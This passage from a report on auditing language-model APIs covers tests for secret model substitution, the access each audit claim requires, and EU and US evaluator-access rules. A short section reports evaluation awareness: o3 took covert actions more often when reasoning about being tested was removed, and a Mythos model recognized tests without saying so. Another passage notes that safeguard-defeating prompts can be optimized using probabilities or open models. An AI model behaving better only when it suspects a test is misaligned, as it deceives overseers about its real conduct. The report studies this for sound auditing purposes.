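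A provider can also quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits (4 instead of 16, for example). This makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its probabilities. Technical faults can have similar effects. According to the same paper, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and went undetected for weeks.

Some model substitutions are documented. When Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline a request, Anthropic lets developers automatically retry it with Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. An auditor testing an app that uses this option could receive an older model's answers to some of the most sensitive requests. Resellers, however, have a financial reason to substitute models secretly, because they can charge for an expensive model and send the requests to a cheap one.

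Every test for such differences starts from a null hypothesis, a claim assumed true until the data contradict it. The claim might be that the endpoint's outputs have the same distribution as before, or that the endpoint runs the named model under some reasonable settings. A provider that lowers the temperature makes the first claim false but not the second, so the auditor has to decide which one to test.

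### Why identical requests give different numbers

An unchanged endpoint can return slightly different logprobs for the same request. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, computing 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

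Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the calculations for each one. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around an average. These fluctuations can also change the generated text when two tokens are nearly tied.

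Providers can remove much of this noise. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that produced identical logits and tokens in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU. Logits still differed by about 10⁻⁷ between GPU types.

### Sampling an answer or reading its probability

Suppose an endpoint answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time, and an update raises this to 55%. An auditor who sees only text has to compare the share of "yes" in n answers from before the update with the share in n answers from after it. For an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor needs

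n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² = 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The auditor therefore needs 3,120 answers in total.

If the endpoint returns logprobs, the noise between repeated readings replaces the sampling variance in the formula. In the noisier of the tests by Price and colleagues described earlier, probabilities varied by about 1.9% between repeats, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 0.50. For the shift of 0.05, the formula then gives n = 0.6, so one reading before and one after would be enough if the auditor already knew how noisy the readings were. For a shift from 0.50 to 0.51, the auditor would need 15 readings on each side, compared with about 39,000 samples on each side without logprobs.

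The auditor should take more readings to estimate the noise and spread them over time, because readings taken close together may share the same error.

### Tracking logprobs over time

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues turned such readings into a test. They send a one-letter prompt ten times on each of two occasions, and each time request one output token and the list of top-K logprobs. They average each token's logprob on each occasion, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and then average these differences across tokens. If a token is missing from a list, they give it the lowest logprob on that list.

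The null hypothesis is that both sets of ten readings come from the same distribution. The test repeatedly shuffles the 20 readings into two random groups of ten. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the one between the original sets, the endpoint has probably changed.

They tried the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, including some with only one step of further training. It distinguished altered from original models with an average AUROC of 0.915. They don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

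They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody has confirmed what most of these were. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. In one case the tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't, which probably reflects a superficial change to the tokenizer. The method detects shifts in output but can't distinguish an updated model from new hardware.

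### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for endpoints that return only text. The auditor collects completions of the same prompts from the endpoint and a trusted reference, then tests the null hypothesis that both have the same output distribution.

The test measures similarity with a kernel, a function that scores how alike two completions are. The best kernel they tried counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

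average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose the reference model returns "the red car" and "the red bus", and the endpoint returns "the blue car" and "the blue van". The two reference outputs match in two word positions, and so do the two endpoint outputs. The four comparisons between the samples give 2, 1, 1 and 1 matches, an average of 1.25. The statistic adds the two within-sample values and subtracts twice this average, giving 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. If both samples came from the same distribution, the statistic would average zero.

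With 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to generated text.) It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in 2024, 11 differed from the published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

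The test's main weakness is its sensitivity to harmless differences in prompts and settings. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added role prompts or retrieved documents to endpoints running the correct model, or changed the temperature, and the test rejected 29 of 30. Many of those rejections were arguably correct, because a new system prompt changes the output distribution. But if the auditor reported that the endpoint was running the wrong model, the accusation would be false.

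### Fingerprints from short answers

Other tests are meant to identify the model itself. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks for one-word answers to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models' choices are biased in characteristic ways. Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, Llama 3.3 favored 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 samples.

The full test has ten such tasks, each in four languages. With 15 answers to each version, it takes 600 requests. The auditor measures the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the endpoint's answers and those of a trusted reference, and concludes that the models differ if it exceeds a threshold. At the threshold where both errors are equally common, the test misses 7.3% of substitutions and falsely flags 7.3% of genuine models. With 120 requests, both rates rise to 10.6%.

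A 7.3% false-alarm rate is too high for accusations based on one test. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would correctly flag about 46 and falsely flag about 69. The test is also less accurate when the reference comes from a different host. In 10 of 34 comparisons, the same model on two hosts differed more than some pairs of different models did.

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) uses obscure facts instead. The auditor looks for questions that the reference model answers consistently, even if wrongly, but other models often answer differently. For example, GPT-5.4 repeatedly gave the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint's answers differ from the recorded answers no more often than the reference model's own answers differ between runs.

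For Claude Opus 4.6, the official endpoint's answers disagreed with its own recorded answers on 4.3% of 681 questions. To allow for uncertainty in that rate, the test uses a 99% upper limit, about 6.4%. An endpoint then fails if its answers disagree with the recorded ones on more than roughly 8% of the questions. One reseller's endpoint disagreed on 19.7% and another's on 47.9%.

KBF detected all 155 substitutions of one model for a similarly priced or cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the correct model or in a later set of 28 tests. Zero false alarms in 44 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6.6%, by the formula used earlier for harmful replies.

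The method tolerates changes in settings so well that it misses some real changes to the model, and it flagged none of nine quantized endpoints. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a similar test's ability to detect 4-bit weights depended on the model and the questions. KBF's recorded answers can also go out of date. All 16 references were stable for seven weeks, but after about six months GLM-5's disagreement with itself had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

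Across eleven resale platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, 10 of which claimed to serve Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. On seven platforms that sold these models at two prices, the cheaper versions disagreed with the reference about 16% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the more expensive ones. This pattern is consistent with deliberate substitution but doesn't prove it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) likewise found that one reseller's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 failed model equality tests. It warns that passing such a test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the result covers only the samples tested.

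### When only some requests go to another model

A reseller can reduce its chance of being caught by using a cheaper model for only some answers. KBF needs two rounds of questions to detect this reliably, and even then it reaches 95% detection only when the cheaper model handles 15–55% of requests, depending on the models.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) can detect smaller shares if the auditor has the named model's weights. The auditor collects 200 responses and calculates how improbable each is under the named model, compared with what that model would typically write. Fitting a temperature corrects for shifts that affect every response, such as those from the provider's sampling settings. The auditor then counts the responses that are still more improbable than expected by over three standard deviations.

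The method's null hypothesis is that the endpoint runs the named model under one of 16–19 legitimate configurations. When 10% of responses came from another model, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. Its highest false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%. Model equality testing, adjusted to accept the same range of legitimate configurations, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tested on.

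Truncation can make this method fail on long responses. When the researchers scored responses of up to 400 tokens with only the top 20 tokens at each position, detection fell from 69% to 8%, because the evidence comes from unlikely tokens, which a short list omits. The same truncation made no difference on responses of up to 30 tokens. The 69% was for a substitute served by a provider other than the developer, and that substitute was the previous release of the named model. When the developer's own platform served it, the method almost never detected the substitution in long responses, even with the full vocabulary.

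### How the tests compare

The detection rates in this table aren't directly comparable, because the tests looked for different kinds of change.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Size of one check | Detection | False alarms | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Same first-token logprobs at both times | 10 readings each time | AUROC 0.915 for small changes | Chosen by the auditor | Needs logprobs |
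| Model equality testing | Same output distribution | 250 completions per side | Median 77.4% for quantization and watermarks | 5% | Reacts to harmless settings |
| One-word answers | Same model as the reference | 600 answers | 92.7% of full substitutions | 7.3% | Varies between hosts |
| KBF | No more disagreement than the reference has with itself | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | 155 of 155 full substitutions | 0 of 44 | Misses quantization |
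| API-TAIL | Named model under legitimate settings | 200 responses | At least 69% in 13 of 16 tests of 10% substitution | At most 6.9% | Needs the model's weights |

### Losing temperature control, direct answers or logprobs

Text-only tests can be far more sensitive if the auditor can set the temperature. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a shift in one answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.55 becomes a shift from 0.50 to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.1. The auditor then needs about 20 samples on each side instead of 1,560.

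Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues build on this by finding prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the output varies even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. They sample each of five such prompts three times. If both tokens are equally likely, the three draws for a prompt match a quarter of the time on an unchanged endpoint, so they would match on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting small changes. It can't work in this form on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which don't let users lower the temperature.

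A fixed temperature harms the other tests less. Raw logprobs don't depend on it, and Bruckner samples at temperature 1. Model equality testing still works if the reference uses the same settings, which is easy to arrange when an auditor compares an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones. For a third-party host of an open model, the auditor may have to guess the settings.

Mandatory reasoning causes more trouble, because it can make the first visible token's logprob vary widely between runs of an unchanged model. Bruckner excludes models whose reasoning users can't turn off. The short output limit in that test is also a problem, because Anthropic counts reasoning toward the limit and a response can end before any visible text. API-TAIL would also be hard to use, since an auditor can't calculate the probability of an answer without the hidden reasoning that preceded it.

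Auditors can still use model equality testing and KBF to compare final answers, though they have to pay for the reasoning. Fang and colleagues created KBF fingerprints for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and one check of Astra cost about $0.67.

If an API stops returning logprobs, only logprob tracking becomes impossible, but an auditor who also can't control the temperature has no cheap replacement. The auditor could probably still catch a reseller that served a budget model as Astra. A small update by OpenAI would be much harder to detect and might take thousands of samples. The tests also require a trusted reference, which for a closed model is usually the company's own API, so an auditor can't use them to confirm that the company served the model it announced.

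### What a provider could supply instead

The simplest evidence is a version identifier that changes whenever the weights, software or settings change. Providers could supply one with very little effort, and auditors would know when to repeat their tests. But auditors have to trust the provider to update it honestly and to count every relevant change. For example, the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 appeared to refer to a fixed version until Together AI redirected it.

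A provider could also let someone reproduce its outputs. *DiFR* (2025) uses the same random seed for the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, so most tokens should match apart from small numerical differences. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. EigenAI goes further by making the calculation exactly repeatable and issuing a receipt that others can check. Both methods require someone other than the provider to have the weights, so for a closed model, the auditor would have to trust a third party to hold them and run the checks.

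*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points to hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. The auditor doesn't need the weights but has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the hardware. The signed statement also has to cover the weights and any hidden system prompt, or the provider could change them without invalidating it.

Cryptographic proofs require less trust in hardware. A provider can commit to a set of weights by publishing a short code that only those weights produce, then prove that an answer came from them without revealing them. Producing these proofs is still slow. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that took several minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters. A proof also shows only that the provider used the committed weights, so the auditor must still confirm that the model it tested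 used the same weights.

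## Which access each kind of finding requires

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can support some findings but not others, whatever the budget. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors can examine a system far more closely if they can also look inside the model and read records of its development. They add that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless the auditors disclose what access they had.

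### Black, grey and white boxes

Casper and colleagues sort access into five categories.

| Category | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model through an interface, without being able to copy it |
| White-box | See all weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further |
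| Outside-the-box | Read about the training data, code, internal tests and deployment |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Gradients show how the model's output would respond to small changes in its input or weights.

The grey-box category includes any access to logits or logprobs, even a top-5 list, which reveals far less than scoring access or the full distribution. Any OpenAI customer who requested logprobs from GPT-4 therefore had slight grey-box access, while a customer of Claude Fable 5.2 has only black-box access. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" tells readers very little about which measurements were possible.

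Casper and colleagues discuss probabilities mainly as a guide for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Suppose a small change to a prompt raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.0001 to 0.0003. An auditor with scoring access can see the increase with two requests. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, an auditor with only text would need about 78,000 samples for each version of the prompt, and would probably give up before learning that the search was working.

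### When restricted outputs are enough

Auditors have the strongest case for deeper access when they want to show that a model doesn't do something. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the prompts are sampled at random. If a random sample of a product's traffic contains no failures, an auditor can put an upper limit on the average failure rate across that traffic, but not on the failure rate for the worst prompt a determined user could find.

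Showing that a model does something requires much less access. If a model outputs thousands of consecutive words from a novel, that demonstrates extraction, whether or not the endpoint returns logprobs. Short lists can also be enough when a method gives little weight to unlikely tokens. For example, Sun and colleagues' search for poisoned tasks worked as well with top-5 lists and the total probability of the remaining tokens as with full distributions. The title of Casper and colleagues' paper, "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits," is too sweeping for findings like these, although they accept that queries are useful.

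Other findings require more than the full distribution. Models increasingly recognize tests, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, and may behave better during them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Exact probabilities collected during an ordinary test would have described the model's better behavior, so an auditor could still have underestimated how often it acts covertly when it doesn't recognize a test.

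The problem has probably grown since then. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves this. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which mentioned being evaluated in 0.8% of cases. In 6.5%, it showed internal signs of recognizing an evaluation without saying so, and Anthropic needed the model's activations to find them. By contrast, an auditor could repeat the o3 experiment without access to the weights if the provider returned the full reasoning and let the model continue from an edited version. Few commercial APIs now allow either.

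### Testing only what users can reach

Some companies have argued for auditing outputs. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right about source code, because the program that runs a language model reveals little about what its trained weights will produce, but it isn't an argument against giving auditors probabilities or weights.

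Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits find more problems even in systems that companies will only offer as black boxes. They are responding to a better version of the argument, which is that customers never see logits, so the risks they face must show up in the text. They note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who optimized a prompt on an open model and then tried it on the closed one. Users can therefore reach failures that an auditor would almost never find by querying the product.

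The objection is partly right, because an auditor with the weights can also produce failures that no customer could trigger. If a model gives bomb-making instructions only after someone alters its activations, the model contains that knowledge, but the product's users may never see the instructions. An audit should report such a result separately from the product's failure rate.

### Minimum access for each claim

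The table gives the minimum access needed to support each claim. An asterisk marks a minimum inferred from formulas or separate experiments rather than from a study that compared kinds of access for that claim.

| Claim | Minimum access | Reason | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product refuses about 30% of customers' requests* | Sampled text, provider's settings | Customers receive the same text | About 3 points either way with 1,000 random prompts, plus judging mistakes |
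| The product gives harmful replies less than once in 10,000* | Sampled text, provider's settings, about 30,000 prompts with no harmful reply | The upper limit is about 3/n | Harmful replies the judge misses, and prompts unlike those sampled |
| The model, apart from its settings and filters, gives harmful replies less than once in 10,000* | Sampled text at T = 1, with no truncation and filters off | Truncation can remove a harmful opening entirely | The same, plus any effect of evaluation awareness |
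| The model is calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it answers directly* | Raw top-K lists that include the likely answers | The answer is one token, and usually a likely one | Different spellings, and replies that start another way |
| The model is calibrated after reasoning* | Sampled text, many runs per question | The answer's logprob depends on the reasoning in that run | Too few runs make a calibrated model look overconfident |
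| The model's entropy at a position is above 3 bits* | Full distribution, or many samples with raw logprobs | Short lists omit much of the tail's entropy | Small with the full distribution |
| The product reproduces a long passage word for word | Sampled text | Long exact matches don't happen by chance | A failed attempt proves little |
| The model has memorized a passage it would almost never generate | Scoring access and matched control texts | No sampling budget reaches a probability of 10⁻²¹ | Control texts that are easier or harder to predict |
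| The endpoint has changed slightly since last month | Top-K lists for a fixed prompt | Logprobs reveal shifts too small for samples to show | The cause, which may be new hardware |
| A reseller has substituted another model | Sampled text and a trusted reference | Models differ in their facts and habits | Missed quantization and partial substitution |
| The model behaves differently when it suspects a test | Full reasoning that the auditor can edit, or activations | The model may not mention its suspicion in its reply | Suspicion that neither method detects |

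A small change in a claim's wording can change the access needed to support it. An auditor can support "this API gave no harmful replies to 30,000 customer prompts" from output text alone, but supporting "this model almost never gives harmful replies" also requires control of the decoding settings and filters.

Most kinds of finding don't require access to the model's weights. A provider could support nearly all of them by offering scoring access, a top-K list that includes the total probability of the remaining tokens, control of decoding settings, and a way to turn off filters. Tests for concealed behavior are the main exception, so the case for white-box access depends heavily on how worried an auditor is about deception, and much less on calibration or memorization.

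### Options between a public API and the weights

Providers can give auditors much of this access without publishing anything. Each way of doing this protects different information and requires the auditor to trust the provider about different things.

A private scoring endpoint accepts a text from an approved auditor and returns the logprob of each token. It reveals much less about the model's final layer than full distributions do. For example, the most direct way to detect Qwen3-0.6B's hidden dimension of 1,024 requires the probabilities of more than 1,024 tokens after each of more than 1,024 prompts. With full distributions, an outsider would need just over 1,000 requests. With only the submitted tokens' probabilities, they would need more than a million, because every position in a text has a different context and each request would therefore give only one token's probability after a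 given prompt.

An auditor needs only about 10,000 requests to check 10,000 passages, so the provider could set a request limit that stops the direct attack without hindering the audit. Cleverer attacks might need fewer requests, but the endpoint also returns no generated solutions that a competitor could use for distillation.

The auditor has to trust that the private endpoint runs the same model as the product and returns raw logprobs, but can partly check this by sampling from the product. If the endpoint gives a one-word answer a probability of 0.30, the product should produce that answer about 300 times in 1,000 draws, give or take 28, if it samples at temperature 1 with no truncation. If the two agree on a few hundred such answers, they probably run the same model, though the provider could still treat particular texts differently.

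Providers could easily give approved auditors longer lists, but the extra tokens often add little. Park and colleagues' refusal measure was still unreliable with 200 tokens per position. It would usually help more to report the total probability of the unlisted tokens and let auditors name the tokens to include, which vLLM already supports. Long lists also reveal more about the model's final layer. If they cover only text the model generates, as OpenAI's do, they don't help with memorized passages. Auditors still have to trust the provider about whether the numbers are raw and which model produced them.

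The provider can also run the auditor's analysis and return only the result. Casper and colleagues describe a version called a flexible query API, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the code to run on the real ones. For a memorization audit, the provider could score 5,000 candidate passages and 5,000 controls and return only the number of candidates above the threshold, which reveals almost nothing about the model's design.

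However, the provider sees the auditor's texts and could block those passages in the product or train the next model on the test questions, which would spoil a repeat of the audit. For similar reasons, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting the privacy of both sides.

The auditor must also trust that the provider ran the code unchanged on the right model. The provider can look up each passage in its own training data, so mixing candidates and controls in random order would not hide which are which. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could reduce the need for trust because neither party can interfere with code running inside them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider such tools promising but still too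 cumbersome for reliable use at scale. For instance, enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

Auditors have the most freedom when they work on-site, where they can inspect weights and activations on the company's computers under supervision, without taking copies away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Auditors could still leak what they remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could carry knowledge from one to another, although Casper and colleagues reply that employees who change jobs may pose a greater risk.

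Even an auditor working on site has to trust that the model on the company's machines is the one its customers use. Comparing that model's outputs with the public endpoint's would help, as would hardware attestation.

Remote white-box access also requires care about which values leave the developer's systems. Casper and colleagues note that releasing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, but that the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest a process for developers to contest particular requests, with someone other than the developer deciding.

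### What European rules grant

The European Commission has the broadest legal power to obtain access. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This access can be through APIs or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

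Those rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow for much more access than an ordinary API provides. The Commission may request weights, source code, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state, including access beyond what employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would expose its tests by recording them.

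Article 2 lists these kinds of access without mentioning logits, probabilities or decoding settings, but it forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A fixed temperature or a list of only the 20 most likely tokens could plausibly count as one, depending on the test. Because each request must specify the technical means and conditions, the Commission should explicitly ask for raw logprobs on texts it supplies.

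This power is available only to the Commission and its appointed experts, so academics and journalists can't invoke it. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts with the provider from at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it could make it harder to appoint the evaluators with the most experience of privileged access, because many gained that experience by working with the companies.

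The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which is more specific about outputs. Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access, "including, as appropriate," to activations, gradients, "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)" and chains of thought, as well as to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators and bars companies from storing or analyzing the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

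The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company could therefore argue that logits aren't necessary for a particular test, and an evaluator could reply that measuring a one-in-a-million behavior without them would take millions of samples. The appendix gives no rule for settling such a disagreement and doesn't mention temperature, top-k or top-p.

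The Code's evaluations focus on the risks of mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so it is of little use to someone measuring a model's calibration on exam questions or its recitation of novels. Companies can also skip external evaluation if the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if they search early and can't find qualified evaluators.

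### What American rules and agreements grant

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) says the audits will cover the developers' safety practices. An auditor could examine many such practices through documents and interviews, so a legal duty to undergo an audit may not give the auditor any token probabilities. A column reprinted from the Chicago Tribune, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), argues that the profession the law relies on doesn't exist yet.

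Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That could make on-site measurement possible, but the evaluators wouldn't necessarily be allowed to query the raw model.

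SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

The White House also finalized a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders couldn't check what access the framework gives evaluators.

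### What evaluators have received in practice

Companies have given a few evaluators more access than the public gets. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and details of known weaknesses. This helps evaluators study a classifier separately from the model behind it, which black-box access doesn't allow. OpenAI also told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

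None of these examples involves token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI as a precedent for sharing logprobs because it provided them in 2023, when ordinary API customers could get them too. Privileged evaluators may since have received logprobs under private agreements. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is often limited to black-box APIs and depends on the developer's discretion.

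Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because logprobs reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. Logprobs help less with long answers, since thousands of different texts may express the same harmful advice.

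Access granted at a company's discretion can also raise doubts about independence. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are working more with outside evaluators amid questions about the science and the field's independence. Government evaluators face similar questions. The American center, now called CAISSI, was set up as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

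### Proposals that grade access

Two proposals from 2026 try to replace the vague word "access" with levels. Charnock and colleagues define three. AL1 is black-box access plus the model's full reasoning, versions without safety training and the ability to switch off filters. AL2 adds logprobs, control of the sampling method, further training on the evaluator's own data, and information about the product's sampling settings. AL3 adds full access to logits, activations and gradients. They think companies could clearly provide AL2 today.

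*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defense institute, with support from Google, adopts the same three levels but puts logits at AL2 instead of AL3 and the model's full reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1. A company and an evaluator could therefore agree on "AL2 access" and expect different things. The paper also sorts the security risks into seven categories, such as model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after an evaluation ends.

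Neither scheme lists scoring access separately. Charnock and colleagues define logprob access as seeing the log-probabilities of output tokens, which would be enough to measure calibration on multiple-choice questions but not to measure whether a model has memorized a novel. An evaluator with logits for any prompt could calculate a passage's probability token by token, though much less efficiently. The omission is understandable in schemes designed mainly for safety evaluations, but a law that copied them could leave copyright auditors without the measurement they most need.

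The table compares what each text or agreement specifies. A dash means the sources discussed here don't settle the point.

| Text or agreement | Status | Probabilities or logits | Decoding settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Law | Not named | Not named |
| EU implementing regulation, Article 2 | In force since 10 August 2026 | Not named, but the Commission can request weights | Not named |
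| EU Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Voluntary | Logits, "as appropriate" | Not named |
| Illinois audit law | Audits from 2028 | — | — |
| US federal bills | Proposals | — | — |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | — | — |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary, unpublished in September 2026 | — | — |
| Charnock and colleagues | Proposal | Logprobs at AL2, full logits at AL3 | Control at AL2 |
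| Hurel and colleagues | Proposal | Logprobs and logits at AL2 | Some control at AL2 |

An auditor negotiating access should name the outputs they need, because "API access" could mean anything from sampled text at a fixed temperature to the probability of every token in a submitted book.

### A reporting checklist

Casper and colleagues' call for disclosure applies to small restrictions as much as to large ones, because a single unreported setting can change a result. The checklist below covers the details readers need to judge or repeat an audit. Its last column gives example entries for an imaginary calibration test on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

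| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the finding describes the model or the endpoint | The model, when answering without reasoning |
| Endpoint and date | Exact model name, host, dates and any version identifier | Developer's own API, 1–3 December 2026, same fingerprint in every response |
| Prompts | Where they came from and how the auditor chose them | Random sample from a public test, with one fixed instruction |
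| Settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p, penalties, reasoning effort and system prompt, with unknown values marked | T = 1, top-p = 1, reasoning off; top-k not disclosed |
| Type of probability | Raw or processed logprobs, and how the auditor knows | Raw; gaps between logprobs stayed the same at T = 0.5 |
| List length | K, and whether the list covers generated or supplied text | 20, generated text only |
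| Hidden tail mass | Its distribution at the positions that decide the result | Median 0.001, 95th percentile 0.04 |
| Missing tokens | How many, the rule for filling them in, and the result under the most extreme values | At least one option missing in 120 questions; calibration error between 0.061 and 0.066 |
| Sample count | Number of prompts and replies per prompt, with the margin of error or upper limit | 1,000 questions, one reply each; accuracy 78%, give or take 2.6 points |
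| Filters and refusals | Blocked, empty and refused replies, counted separately, and any switch to another model | 3 blocked, 0 empty, 12 refused; no switches reported |
| Access refused | What the auditor requested and didn't receive | Scoring access |
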